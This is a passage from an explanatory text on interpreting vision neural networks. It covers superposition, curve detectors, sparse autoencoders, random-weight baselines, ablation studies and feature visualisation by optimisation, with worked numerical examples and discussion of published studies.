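Unit 1 now responds to cats, foxes and cars. The next layer can still recognise a cat by adding the outputs of units 1 and 2, subtracting 1.5 and applying a ReLU. If active units output 1, a cat gives 0.5 and any of the other five things gives zero. But a car next to a tree activates all four units, so the next layer wrongly detects a cat. The scheme works as long as few of the things appear together, which is often true when each picture contains only a handful of thousands of possible things.

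In this toy layer, no single unit detects anything well, although the layer represents all six things clearly. The direction that weights units 1 and 2 equally represents cats, for example. Superposition is an attractive explanation because it would account for unit 55, the low precision of single units and the success of the network as a whole. Some confusing units, however, may instead respond to a single feature that people have no word for.

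### Curve detectors

The most thorough case for a meaningful unit concerns a much simpler feature than a butterfly. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, studied ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 that seem to respond to curves, each at a different angle. They chose curves because sceptics already accepted edge detectors, and because curves are easy to draw. Their evidence, much of it from a neuron called 3b:379, comes from several kinds of test:

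- **Synthesised images.** Optimising an image to activate one of the neurons always produced curves, even with a reward for variety.
- **Images from the whole activation range.** The strongest activations came from curves at the neuron's preferred angle, and weaker ones from curves that were too flat or slightly turned. Values near zero came mostly from straight lines or images without arcs. The most negative values before the ReLU came from curves turned by more than 45 degrees.
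- **Contributions from the previous layer.** Before the ReLU, the neuron's value is a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations plus a constant, so it is possible to calculate exactly how much each one contributed. Many of the images that activated 3b:379 most were of clocks, but the contributions came from the curves in them.
- **Labels by hand.** Cammarata sorted more than 800 images into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images without seeing the activations. The groups separated fairly cleanly by activation.
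- **Rotation.** When the researchers rotated images, each neuron's response rose and fell around its preferred angle, and as one stopped responding another took over.
- **Drawings.** Simple artificial curves produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average. Colour and brightness made little difference, and sharp angles had less effect than rounded ones.

These tests are so convincing together because they have different weaknesses. Real photographs of curves may contain something else that the neuron responds to, so it helps to test it on drawings that contain only a curve. Drawings and synthesised images may be unlike anything the network normally processes, a problem the photographs don't have. A follow-up, *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), adds another kind of evidence by working out the curve-detecting algorithm from the network's weights and rebuilding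 it as a small artificial network.

Judged by the definitions at the start of this section, 3b:379 has high precision when it responds strongly. When it responds weakly, as it usually does, many of the images don't seem to show curves. Cammarata and colleagues therefore weighted each image by the activation it caused, and found that curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's total output. They suspect that some of the rest came from curves too faint for the labeller to notice. After hundreds of images, he was seeing afterimages and could no longer tell whether subtle curves were real.

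The hit rate is less clear. Most of the images labelled as curves activated the neuron only weakly or not at all, which taken at face value means more misses than hits. But strong activations are so rare that even a small rate of labelling errors can outnumber them. If one image in 1,000 contains a clear curve and the labeller wrongly sees a curve in one of every 100 others, there will be about ten false curves for every real one, and each false curve the neuron correctly ignores will count as a miss. For this reason, Cammarata and colleagues didn't publish a plot of precision against hit rate. So even for the best-studied example, the evidence that the neuron responds to curves is much stronger than the evidence about how many it misses.

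They also found that tiny changes in a drawn curve's angle or roundness could change the activation dramatically. A straight edge at the right angle also activates the neurons somewhat. Units are harder to name in the next layer. One unit there looked like a curve detector with odd responses at two other angles, until dataset images suggested that it responds to the rims of cups and pans seen from the side. Curves are also a favourable case because they are simple shapes, detected only a few layers from the input. The study shows that a unit can have a meaning that holds up under close examination, but it does not show that units in deeper layers usually do.

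### Looking for better directions

If superposition is why single units are hard to name, there should be other directions that are easier to name. Sparse autoencoders are one way to search for them. These are added networks that re-express a layer's activations as a list of features, and they are trained to reconstruct the original activations accurately from only a few active features. In the toy layer, a successful autoencoder would re-express the four confusing units as six features, one for each thing.

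Gorton (2024) applied this method to InceptionV1, training autoencoders on five of its early layers, including the one with the curve detectors. At least some neurons that had previously seemed uninterpretable contributed to interpretable features, as superposition would predict.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) compares learned features with the original units in the image half of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. The image network they tested is a transformer, a more recent type of network whose units aren't convolutional filters, but the same question applies to them. For each unit or feature, Pach and colleagues rescaled its activations over many images to a range from 0 to 1. They then used another vision model to measure the similarity of every pair of images, and averaged these similarities, weighting each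 pair by the product of its two activations. A high score means that the images that activate the unit or feature resemble each other.

The best original unit scored 0.01 in every layer tested. With an autoencoder that had as many features as the layer had units, the best feature scored between 0.82 and 0.86 for the better of two designs. With 64 times as many features, the best score was 1.00. A maximum tends to rise when there are more features to choose from, so the comparison at equal size is more informative. At that size, about 90% of the features scored higher than the original units, so the improvement isn't an effect of picking the best feature.

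People broadly agreed with the score. In 1,000 questions, participants saw the 16 most activating images for each of two units and chose the set that looked more focused on one thing. The majority choice matched the score 79% of the time overall, 56% when the two units had similar scores and 94% when their scores were far apart.

The size of the gap between 0.01 and 0.8 may be misleading, however, because of the rescaling. Imagine 1,000 images, ten of which show parrots that are very similar to each other (0.9) and not at all similar to the rest, which are also unlike each other. A feature that gives the parrots 1 and everything else 0 would score 0.9. A unit that gives the parrots 1 and everything else 0.5 would score less than 0.001, although its ten top images are the same parrots, and a threshold of 0.75 would make it a perfect parrot detector. The original units can be negative as well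 as positive, so after rescaling, a typical image probably ends up somewhere in the middle of the range. The score would then penalise them for never being quiet, whatever their strongest activations represent. (This calculation divides by the total weight. The printed formula divides by the number of pairs, but that would give rarely active features a score near zero, not the high scores in the results.)

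A feature could also score highly while missing most of what it supposedly detects. If it were active for five nearly identical photographs of parrots and for none of a thousand other parrot photographs, its images would be very similar but its hit rate would be under 1%. The score therefore doesn't establish that the features are better detectors in Gale and colleagues' sense.

A clean set of features may also leave out part of what the network represents, and the missing part could be the hardest to name. At the setting Pach and colleagues preferred, with about 20 features active per image, the reconstruction captured 67% of the variation in the layer's activations. Allowing only one active feature made the features more focused but lowered this to 31%.

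It is also hard to tell from examples what a feature responds to, as the language model's errors in Gu and colleagues' experiments suggest. But Gu and colleagues didn't run the same test on single units, so this doesn't show that features are worse. Learned features seem to respond to more coherent sets of images than the original units do, but this evidence doesn't settle whether they are more precise. One could test this by taking a concept with reliable labels, setting the thresholds for the best unit and the best feature so that each finds half of the examples, and comparing how many false alarms they produce.

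## Whether the activity shown was learned and is used

A network labels a photograph "cat", and the feature map of one of its later channels is bright on the cat's ear. It is tempting to conclude that the network chose "cat" because of the ear. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. The channel was active on the ear.
2. Training produced this activity.
3. The channel carries information about ears, and not just about fur or sharp outlines.
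4. Later layers use that information.
5. Without it, the network would have given "cat" a lower score.

The feature map shows only that the channel was active on the ear. Finding out whether the channel carries information about ears requires many more pictures, and testing the other three premises requires experiments on the network itself.

A feature map can't show what later layers do, because it depends only on the photograph and the weights up to its own layer. Replacing all the later weights with random numbers would make the network's label no more accurate than chance, but the feature map would stay exactly the same.

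The ear could affect the label even if the premise about training is false, because trained later layers can use a filter that still has its random starting weights. In that case, the bright ear wouldn't be a sign that the network had learned anything about ears, though most readers take it as one.

### What an untrained filter shows

The vertical-edge filter in the first section had weights designed for the job. These nine weights are arbitrary:

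```
 3  -2   1
-1   2  -4
 1   1   0
```

Applied to the picture of the fading stripe from the same section, and followed by a ReLU, they give this feature map:

```
0   0   33
0   0   25
0   0   13
```

The map looks like the output of a detector for the right-hand edges of bright objects, although no training took place. It also fades towards the bottom, as the stripe does.

On a patch of uniform brightness, a filter's output before the ReLU is the brightness times the sum of the weights, plus any bias. The map can therefore change only where the picture changes. The weights above add up to 1, so a uniform area as bright as the stripe would give 9, compared with 33 at the edge. Random weights with a larger sum give something closer to a blurred copy of the photograph. A sharply outlined ear would probably be visible with either set of weights.

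Adding more random layers would blur the pattern, but each activation would still depend on its own patch of the photograph, so the activity would stay roughly in line with whatever caused it. Per-channel normalisation would give the map full contrast, however small the activations were.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues found a similar effect in attribution heatmaps. They applied several attribution methods to a tiny network with one random three-by-three filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The heatmaps resembled an edge detector's output. Many of these methods use the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. In this network, a pixel's gradient depends on which of the nine windows containing it produce a positive value, because the ReLU sets the rest to zero. In a uniform area, either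 all nine do or none do, so neighbouring pixels have the same gradient. At an edge, only some do, so the edge stands out. The researchers suggest only tentatively that the same principle applies to networks with many layers.

A bright ear in a feature map needs to be compared with the result from an untrained network. One can give the same architecture new random weights, run the same photograph through it and draw the maps by the same rule. If the ear is just as bright in the new maps, the original map is not evidence of learning.

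### The test that some heatmaps failed

Adebayo and colleagues made this comparison for attribution heatmaps, not feature maps. In one test, they randomised the weights of Inception v3, a trained ImageNet classifier, in 17 stages from the output back to the input. After each stage, they compared the new heatmaps with the originals. They also randomised single layers and left the rest intact. A method that explains what the network learned should produce very different heatmaps once the learned weights are gone.

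In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of a training set and trained a network until it matched these labels on more than 95% of the training pictures. Such a network has memorised meaningless labels and does no better than chance on new pictures. They compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They point out that a heatmap for a CT scan could not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis if it looked the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses.

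Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed these tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed however much of the network was random. Combining it with Grad-CAM gave the same result. On one measure of visual similarity, however, the heatmaps from Grad-CAM alone stayed about as close to the originals as those of the methods that failed.

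Some heatmaps looked much the same after randomisation even though the signed scores behind them had changed. Integrated gradients, for example, multiplies an averaged gradient by the pixel values, so the input image remains visible in the heatmap. In one heatmap, a bird was still recognisable after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. The ranking of the pixels also stayed similar when they ignored the signs of the scores, but with the signs included, the correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost immediately. A heatmap that shows only the size of each score, and not whether it counts for or against the label, would therefore have hidden the change.

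A method may also fail a test because of the pictures used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. With these images, guided backpropagation passed too, because its heatmaps highlighted the object that mattered and looked different from those of a random network. If a photograph contains only a bird on a plain background, there is little else for any heatmap to highlight. The same is true of feature maps, so a fair test of the ear channel would use photographs that also contain other objects with sharp outlines.

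Adebayo and colleagues propose rejecting a method for a task if its output stays the same under changes that matter for the task. A feature map meets this standard for describing a layer's activity but not for explaining a label, because it doesn't change when the layers that produce the label are randomised.

### Random language models with describable features

More recently, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the control to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained the autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of these models with random weights. In some copies, the random weights had the same mean and variance as the trained ones.

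They then drew 100 features from each autoencoder at random. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in new passages activated the feature. For the largest model they tested, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped, but for the smallest, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each word, and its scores were close to chance.

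Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens (words or pieces of words) activated each feature. In the random models, features tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, rather than to concepts. In the trained model, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they were becoming more abstract. A feature that responds only to the word "nature" is easy to describe, and a random network can have one because the word is in the text and the random weights don't erase it. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score doesn't show that autoencoders find something real in trained models, not that autoencoders find nothing real there.

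In a forum discussion of the result, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter made the same point about single-token features and blamed the scoring method. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, supports this view. For one Pythia model, autoencoders trained on the real network beat those trained on a random copy by a wide margin on most measures that use human-defined categories, but only slightly on automatic descriptions. A simple classifier reading the random network's activations still reached 84% accuracy, compared with 94% for the trained network, so a layer can carry a lot of information about its input without having learned anything.

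Other measures separate trained from random networks better:

- *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also reports high description scores for a random copy of the language model GPT-2. But when the autoencoder's training started from a different random state, the same features didn't come back.
- *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for readable features in the original units of three language models, without an autoencoder. In the untrained copies of two models, none of 175 candidates reached the required score. In the third, 11 did.

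These results come from text, so they don't show how often an untrained image network would produce a convincing ear channel. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scan study that found apparent activity in a dead fish, describes how to turn such a comparison into a statistical test. One computes a score for the trained network, computes the same score for many random networks, and then works out

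```
p = (1 + random networks scoring at least as high) / (1 + random networks)
```

For the ear, each channel could be scored by the share of its activity that falls on the ear, and each network by the highest score among the layer's channels. If none of 99 random networks scored at least as high as the trained network, *p* would be 0.01, and if nine did, it would be 0.10. The best channel has to be taken from each random network too, because otherwise the test would compare the best of 512 channels in the trained network with an arbitrary channel in a random one.

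### Removing one channel at a time

A channel that passes this test could still have no effect on the label. Researchers usually check this by ablation. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) set one unit's activations to zero for every input and measured how much worse the network performed. They tested a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer ConvNet for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They also calculated each unit's selectivity for the class that activated it most on average.

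Removing the most selective units did not do the most damage, as it should have if the networks relied mainly on them. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective channels tended to do less damage. Most of this negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective channels was no more harmful than removing others.

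Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units, or images synthesised to activate single units, may be misleading. However, their evidence concerns selectivity for classes, and they acknowledge that they didn't measure selectivity for features such as ears or curves. Gale and colleagues later showed that the selectivity index is also a poor guide to what a unit detects, which may explain why it predicts the unit's importance badly.

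Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that the damage looks different when measured class by class. They used an AlexNet trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. One channel in its last convolutional layer responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a channel that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the channels in this layer, removing the channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

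A large loss of accuracy in one class barely changes overall accuracy, which is an average over 365 classes of equal size. A loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average by 0.06 points, and a loss of 15 lowers it by 0.04. The losses for youth hostels and bedrooms could therefore account for about half of the overall fall of 0.2 points. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing more selective units reduced overall accuracy less, but they also found that it reduced accuracy more in the worst-affected class.

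Looking only at the worst-hit of 365 classes exaggerates the damage somewhat, because a few photographs will change label by chance whichever channels one removes. Zhou and colleagues checked for this by removing random mixtures of channels. The worst-hit class lost less accuracy than when they removed single channels, so chance doesn't explain the whole effect. When they removed the five channels that mattered most to a class, one after another, its accuracy fell by about 28 points on average, whereas removing random channels made almost no difference.

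Part of the disagreement may come from differences between the networks. Morcos and colleagues' ConvNets used batch normalisation, a training technique that standardises each channel's values over a batch of images. They found that this technique made channels less selective. Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet didn't use it, and when they added it, single channels mattered less to particular classes. The bed channel may therefore be more typical of older networks than of newer ones.

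The result for particular classes is more relevant to the cat's ear. But even a large fall in accuracy on cats wouldn't show that the channel mattered in classifying this photograph. To test that, one would have to remove the channel and run the photograph through the network again.

### What ablation can miss

A channel can matter even if removing it doesn't change the network's label. For example, two channels might each output 10 for an ear, and the next layer might add these outputs, subtract 5 and apply a ReLU. The result is 15 with both channels, 5 with either one alone and 0 with neither. If any positive result is enough for the label "cat", removing the channels one at a time will make both look useless, even though the label depends on having at least one of them.

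This redundancy probably explains some conflicting results. According to *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), one study's results matched those of Morcos and colleagues when it removed single units, but selective units seemed beneficial when it removed many units together. A well-known neuron in a language model tracks whether a product review is positive or negative, but Leavitt and Morcos (2020) report in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that removing it hardly affected the network's ability to recognise sentiment. The neuron clearly carried the information, so the network must have had it elsewhere too.

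During training, a network can also come to rely less on single channels in one layer and more on those in another. Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet while randomly switching off half the channels in its last convolutional layer at each step. Single channels in that layer then mattered much less to particular classes, while channels in the layer before mattered more. A channel's apparent importance therefore depends on how the rest of the network has adapted.

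Ablation can also exaggerate importance. The later layers were trained with the channel present, so removing it can give them combinations of activations they never received in training. The label may then change because this input is unfamiliar rather than because the layers lack information about ears. The replacement value also matters. Morcos and colleagues expected fixing a unit at an unusual value to do a lot of damage, and found that setting channels to their average activation hurt the CIFAR-10 networks more than setting them to zero. A likely reason is that many channels are often at zero after a ReLU but rarely at their average.

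Finally, ablation can't show whether a network had to learn a selective unit. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by penalising class selectivity during training, and found that networks could do without most of it and sometimes performed better. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity does seem to matter during the first passes through the training data. A trained network may therefore contain selective units that were more useful earlier in training.

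### A claim about ears that could fail

Leavitt and Morcos argue that researchers too often stop at an intuition that a picture has given them. A striking picture can create a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it represents the network faithfully, and they recommend being more sceptical the more intuitive it seems. They ask for claims that some specific result could prove wrong, with an alternative explanation, a baseline and a numerical measurement. As an illustration, they take a vague claim about selective neurons and strengthen it in steps. The same can be done for the ear, with an imaginary channel 87:

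| Strength | Claim | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Ear features are the foundation of cat recognition. | No result would count against it. |
| Weak | If ears matter, some channel will be active on ears. | A large layer may contain one by accident, even without training. |
| Average | Removing channel 87 will lower accuracy on cats. | A channel for fur would pass too. |
| Strong | Removing channel 87 will lower the cat score much more when the ears are visible than when they are hidden. | It needs new pictures and a threshold fixed in advance. |

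One could test the strong claim using three versions of 200 cat photographs: the original, one with the ears painted over, and one with an equally large patch of the cat's back painted over, to control for the effect of painting. One would then remove channel 87 and record how far the cat score falls for each version. If it falls equally in all three, the channel contributes something other than ears. If it hardly falls at all, the network may not use the channel, or other channels may carry the same information.

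For this last case, Leavitt and Morcos's version includes the rival hypothesis that the feature belongs to a mixture of channels. If so, removing the mixture that best tracks ears should lower the score more than removing any single channel. If that prediction also fails, the claim that the network relies on ears has little support.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that research using interventions now comes closer to this standard, though most of its hypotheses are only weakly to moderately falsifiable. The paper calls for a stable unit, predictable effects and clear criteria for success.

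Zhou and colleagues tested whether what a channel responds to predicts what the network uses it for. They trained a simple classifier on channels from three copies of AlexNet, using each channel's Network Dissection scores for over a thousand labelled concepts. The classifier then had to predict, for channels from two other copies, which of the 365 scene classes would be harmed most by the channel's removal. It was right 38.7% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing. A channel's responses therefore help predict its use, but the classifier was still wrong more often than right.

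## Whether images made by optimisation escape these problems

Many of the difficulties so far arise because photographs show several things at once and have to be picked out of a dataset. Images made by optimisation seem to avoid both problems, since they contain no photographed scene and are generated rather than selected.

### Climbing from noise

If *f*(*x*) is a unit's activation for the image *x*, the aim is to find

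```
x* = arg max f(x)
```

which means the image with the highest activation. Nobody can try every possible image, so the algorithm starts with random noise and improves it in small steps. At each step it calculates the gradient of the activation and moves every pixel a little in the direction that helps:

```
x ← x + η × ∂f/∂x
```

The learning rate η sets the size of the steps. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) explains that the algorithm finds only a local maximum. This is a peak near the starting point, and there may be higher ones elsewhere. The result can therefore depend on the starting noise, the learning rate and the number of steps.

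For the vertical-edge filter from the first section, one can do the climb by hand. At a single position, the gradient is simply the filter's weights, as long as the activation is above zero. Every step darkens the left column of the patch, brightens the right column and leaves the middle one alone. If pixels range from 0 to 9, the climb ends with a black left column, a white right column and an activation of 27. The middle column still contains its original noise, because its weights are zero. (If the left column happens to start out brighter than the right, the ReLU returns zero, the gradient is zero too, and nothing changes.)

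Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* maximise a whole channel, not one position, and this changes the result for the edge filter. In an image three pixels high where every row is 0 0 0 0 9 9 9 9, the filter fits at six positions and is active at two. If every row is 0 0 9 9 0 0 9 9, it is active at four. A field of fine stripes therefore maximises the channel, and someone who saw that image might call the channel a stripe detector.

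One can also optimise an image for a label, maximising either the label's score before the softmax or its probability afterwards. According to *Feature Visualization*, the easiest way to raise the probability is often to make the other labels unlikely, so an image for "cat" might mostly contain evidence against "dog". Maximising the score before the softmax gave better-looking images.

### Why the raw result is useless

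For units in deeper layers, this simple procedure mostly produces the fine, noise-like patterns mentioned earlier. Longer optimisation tends to bring out some of what the unit detects, but the patterns still dominate. They seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with changes that people hardly notice but that make the network give the wrong label.

*Feature Visualization* offers only a partial explanation. When a three-wide window moves two pixels at a time, it covers the pixels in a row alternately once and twice, so every second pixel tends to get a larger adjustment. Pooling has a similar effect because it passes the gradient only to the largest number in each block. Both leave checkerboards in the gradient, which the optimisation steps add to the image. The number of pixels probably matters too. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If changing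 each by 0.01 in the right direction adds only 0.0001 to the activation, changing all of them adds about 15, and nobody would see the difference.

To get useful images, researchers add a regulariser, a rule that favours some images over others regardless of how strongly they activate the unit. They may penalise total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at each step, although this also removes genuine edges. They may also shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after these changes can build up. Some researchers use an image generator trained on photographs to produce the candidates. This gives the most realistic results, but it may be unclear what came from the network being studied and what came from the generator.

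Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* come from 2,560 optimisation steps with random shifts of up to 16 pixels, changes in size of up to 5% and rotations of up to 5 degrees. The algorithm adjusts the strengths of waves of different frequencies that add up to the image, rather than the pixels directly, which reduces fine patterns. The article leaves open whether this only speeds up the optimisation or also changes which local maximum it reaches.

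It also places all these methods on a spectrum from optimisation without any regulariser to a search through dataset photographs. Stronger regularisation makes the images more realistic but brings back the risk of misleading correlations, which was the reason for using optimisation instead of photographs.

### From a dog's head to fur

*Feature Visualization* argues that optimisation is useful because it separates what causes a unit to activate from what merely accompanies the cause. If a unit responds to fur, the photographs that activate it will mostly show whole dogs, with eyes, ears and a lawn. Optimisation adds a lawn to the image only if a lawn raises the activation.

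The article's example is the dog-fur unit mentioned earlier, unit 143 in mixed4a, a middle layer of GoogLeNet. Simple optimisation produced an image with two eyes and edges that all curved downwards, so the unit first seemed to respond to the tops of dogs' heads. When the algorithm produced several images and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards. A detector for the tops of heads should have needed both eyes and downward curves, so the remaining candidate was fur texture. The photographs that activated the unit were broadly consistent with this, and one of them showed the spoon that looked like dog fur.

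The photograph of the spoon is the best evidence in the example, because it shows the texture without the dog. The first synthesised image suggested the wrong answer. Its eyes may well have raised the activation somewhat, which would make them a cause, but the unit can activate without them. An image that maximises the activation can contain everything that adds to it, without showing how much each part adds. Painting over the eyes and measuring the activation again would show how much they contribute.

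In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) doubt that optimisation fully removes correlates. A unit that detects part of an animal's face may become associated with grass because many training photographs show animals outdoors. They argue that ordinary optimisation does not discourage grass, so grass can appear in the image even though it is irrelevant.

### Asking for several different images

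Unit 143 also shows that a single synthesised image, like a single photograph, may reveal only one facet of what a unit responds to. The reward for being different, known as a diversity term, is meant to fix this. It compares the images by their activations in a layer. For each image *a*, the algorithm multiplies the activations of every two channels *i* and *j* position by position and adds up the products:

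```
Ga[i, j] = Σ (channel i × channel j), over all positions
```

The resulting table, called a Gram matrix, records which channels are active together. Treating each table as one long list of numbers, the algorithm then computes

```
C = − Σ (Ga · Gb) / (|Ga| × |Gb|), over all pairs a ≠ b
```

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products, and |G| is the square root of the sum of G's squared entries. The fraction is 1 for two identical tables and smaller for different ones. The algorithm maximises *C* together with the unit's activation.

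Suppose a layer has only two channels, one for fur and one for eyes, and two positions. In the first image, both channels output 1 at both positions, so all four entries of its table are 2. In the second, only the fur channel is active, and the entries are 2, 0, 0 and 0. The fraction is 4 / (4 × 2) = 0.5, so this pair scores better than two copies of the first image. Moving a pattern elsewhere in the image would not improve the score, because the sums ignore position.

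*Feature Visualization* warns that the diversity term can introduce unrelated things, such as eyes, and can make the images differ in unnatural ways. For a unit that responded to several kinds of ball, the images mixed footballs and golf balls instead of showing each clearly. The user also chooses the number of images, so if a unit has only one facet and the user asks for four, the algorithm still has to make them differ. All four will show only what activates the unit strongly, whereas photographs can also show what activates it moderately or hardly at all.

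*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a method that starts from a reference image and looks for another that is as different as possible but activates the unit just as strongly. One experiment used ten photographs for each of 12 class units in a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. The new images differed substantially from the photographs but produced the same level of activation. A large difference in pixels can be uninteresting, such as a change in brightness, so someone still has to interpret the results. But they illustrate how many images can share one activation value.

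### What the regulariser contributes

Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, argues that adding a regulariser is already an interpretation of the unit, made before anyone views the image. The patterns that activate a unit most mean nothing to people, so researchers use a regulariser to favour natural images. The result expresses the network's internal state in terms of natural images, whether or not these are the right terms.

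Suppose, for example, that the algorithm maximises the edge filter's total activation minus a penalty, which is the total variation multiplied by some strength. The table compares the two striped and edged pictures from above with plain grey.

| Each of the three rows | Total activation | Total variation | Score at strength 0.5 | Score at strength 1.5 | Score at strength 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
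| 0 0 9 9 0 0 9 9 | 108 | 81 | 67.5 | −13.5 | −94.5 |
| 0 0 0 0 9 9 9 9 | 54 | 27 | 40.5 | 13.5 | −13.5 |
| 5 5 5 5 5 5 5 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the same filter, a weak penalty selects the stripes, a medium one the edge and a strong one the plain grey. Someone who already believes the filter is an edge detector will find the medium setting the most convincing.

*Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), however, reports that images for ImageNet classes stayed broadly stable when the regulariser settings varied, and that people could easily recognise the class. This suggests that small changes in the settings matter little, but it doesn't answer Offert's objection. In the table, every penalty strength between 1 and 2 selects the edge, but it is still the penalty that rules out the stripes. Output units are also the easiest case, because people know in advance what their images should show.

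Offert's example is a network that Yahoo built to recognise pornography. Gabriel Goh synthesised the images that it rated least pornographic, which showed hills, streams and other pleasant scenery. Goh suspected that the training data had included such scenes as examples of harmless pictures. Offert sees a human bias here, since somebody had turned "not pornographic" into a positive idea. If Goh was right, the images revealed something true and surprising about the network, which counts in favour of the method. But Goh used an image generator as the regulariser, so some of the scenery may have come from the generator. Comparing the network's scores for photographs of hills and of, say, offices would help to settle the question. Offert advises showing many images instead of presenting one as the network's internal state.

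Selection also affects images made by optimisation. *Feature Visualization* shows hand-picked random directions, for example, though it also publishes images for every channel in GoogLeNet. Critics of the method face similar choices. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) ran the optimisation for between 6 and 512 steps for the pictures in their opening figure, depending on what looked best, and they remark that there is no principled way to choose.

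### Do the images pass through the network like photographs?

Geirhos and colleagues reason that if a synthesised image of a cat explains how a network processes photographs of cats, it should activate roughly the same units as those photographs throughout the network. They tested this on the output units of Inception-V1 (GoogLeNet), because each has a known class. They picked ten classes at random and synthesised ten images for each.

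For each layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations for two images. They did this for pairs of photographs from the same class, for photographs from different classes, and for photographs paired with synthesised images of their class. Then they scaled the results:

```
scaled similarity = (synthetic − different) / (same − different)
```

A scaled similarity of 1 means the synthesised image is as similar to photographs of its class as they are to each other, and 0 means it is no more similar to them than a photograph of something else is. If two cat photographs had a correlation of 0.50, a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph 0.30, and a cat photograph and a synthesised cat 0.32, the scaled similarity would be (0.32 − 0.30) / (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.1.

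The scaled similarity stayed near 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers, meaning that photographs of a class had about as little in common with its synthesised images as with photographs of other classes. The similarity rose in the last third. Two other similarity measures showed the same pattern.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar image would do badly by repeating the comparison with photographs from two other datasets, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. In all but the last few layers, photographs of the same kind in these datasets were still more similar to each other than the ImageNet photographs were to the synthesised images. An ordinary shift to unfamiliar photographs therefore doesn't explain the result, although synthesised images may be much stranger than any photograph.

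Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. Their evidence supports a weaker claim, partly because they compared all the activations in a layer, including their positions. The largest layer has 802,816 activations (64 channels of 112 × 112). Photographs usually have one object near the middle and a background, whereas a synthesised image often repeats its pattern everywhere, so two images could activate the same channels in different places and get a low similarity score. Averaging each channel over its positions before the comparison would show how much of the measured difference comes from layout.

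Second, the rank correlation gives every activation the same weight, whether or not it affects the label. A synthesised cat with no sofa behind it will differ from a photograph of a cat on a sofa in all the channels that respond to sofas. The most important comparison is between the channels that raise the score for "cat" in photographs and those that raise it in the synthesised image. Third, early layers mostly respond to edges and colours, so photographs of the same class should be hardly more alike there than photographs of different classes, and a value near 0 means little. Geirhos and colleagues accept that different low-level features would be harmless, and base their argument on the middle layers, where the units supposedly respond to parts of objects.

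The test also covers only output units in one network, so it doesn't show that an image synthesised for a curve detector, a few layers from the input, has the same problem. But it does show that an image can strongly activate a unit by a route that photographs hardly use. People had mostly assumed, without checking, that a synthesised image represents the unit's normal behaviour, and anyone who claims this has to provide evidence for it.

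An image that passed the test could still mislead. Geirhos and colleagues describe a unit that responds to grass in a dataset where every cow stands on grass. A realistic image of a cow in a meadow would pass, although the unit doesn't respond to the cow.

*Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) is a more recent parallel. It starts from a white canvas and makes sparse edits until a vision model represents the result much as it represents a chosen photograph. When this nearly blank image was gradually blended into the photograph, its similarity to the photograph in the model's representation often dropped sharply before recovering. If the edits were a faint version of the photograph's content, one would expect the similarity to stay high. However, a blend superimposes two images, so blending two ordinary photographs of the same thing might also cause a dip.

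### Two functions with the same peak

Geirhos and colleagues also ask what anyone could learn in principle from the image with the highest activation. Imagine a unit whose input is a single number between 0 and 1. Its activation is lowest at 0, where it is 0, and highest at 1, where it is 1. Both of these functions fit:

```
f1 rises slowly from 0 to 0.05 at the midpoint, then steeply to 1
f2 rises steeply from 0 to 0.95 at the midpoint, then slowly to 1
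```

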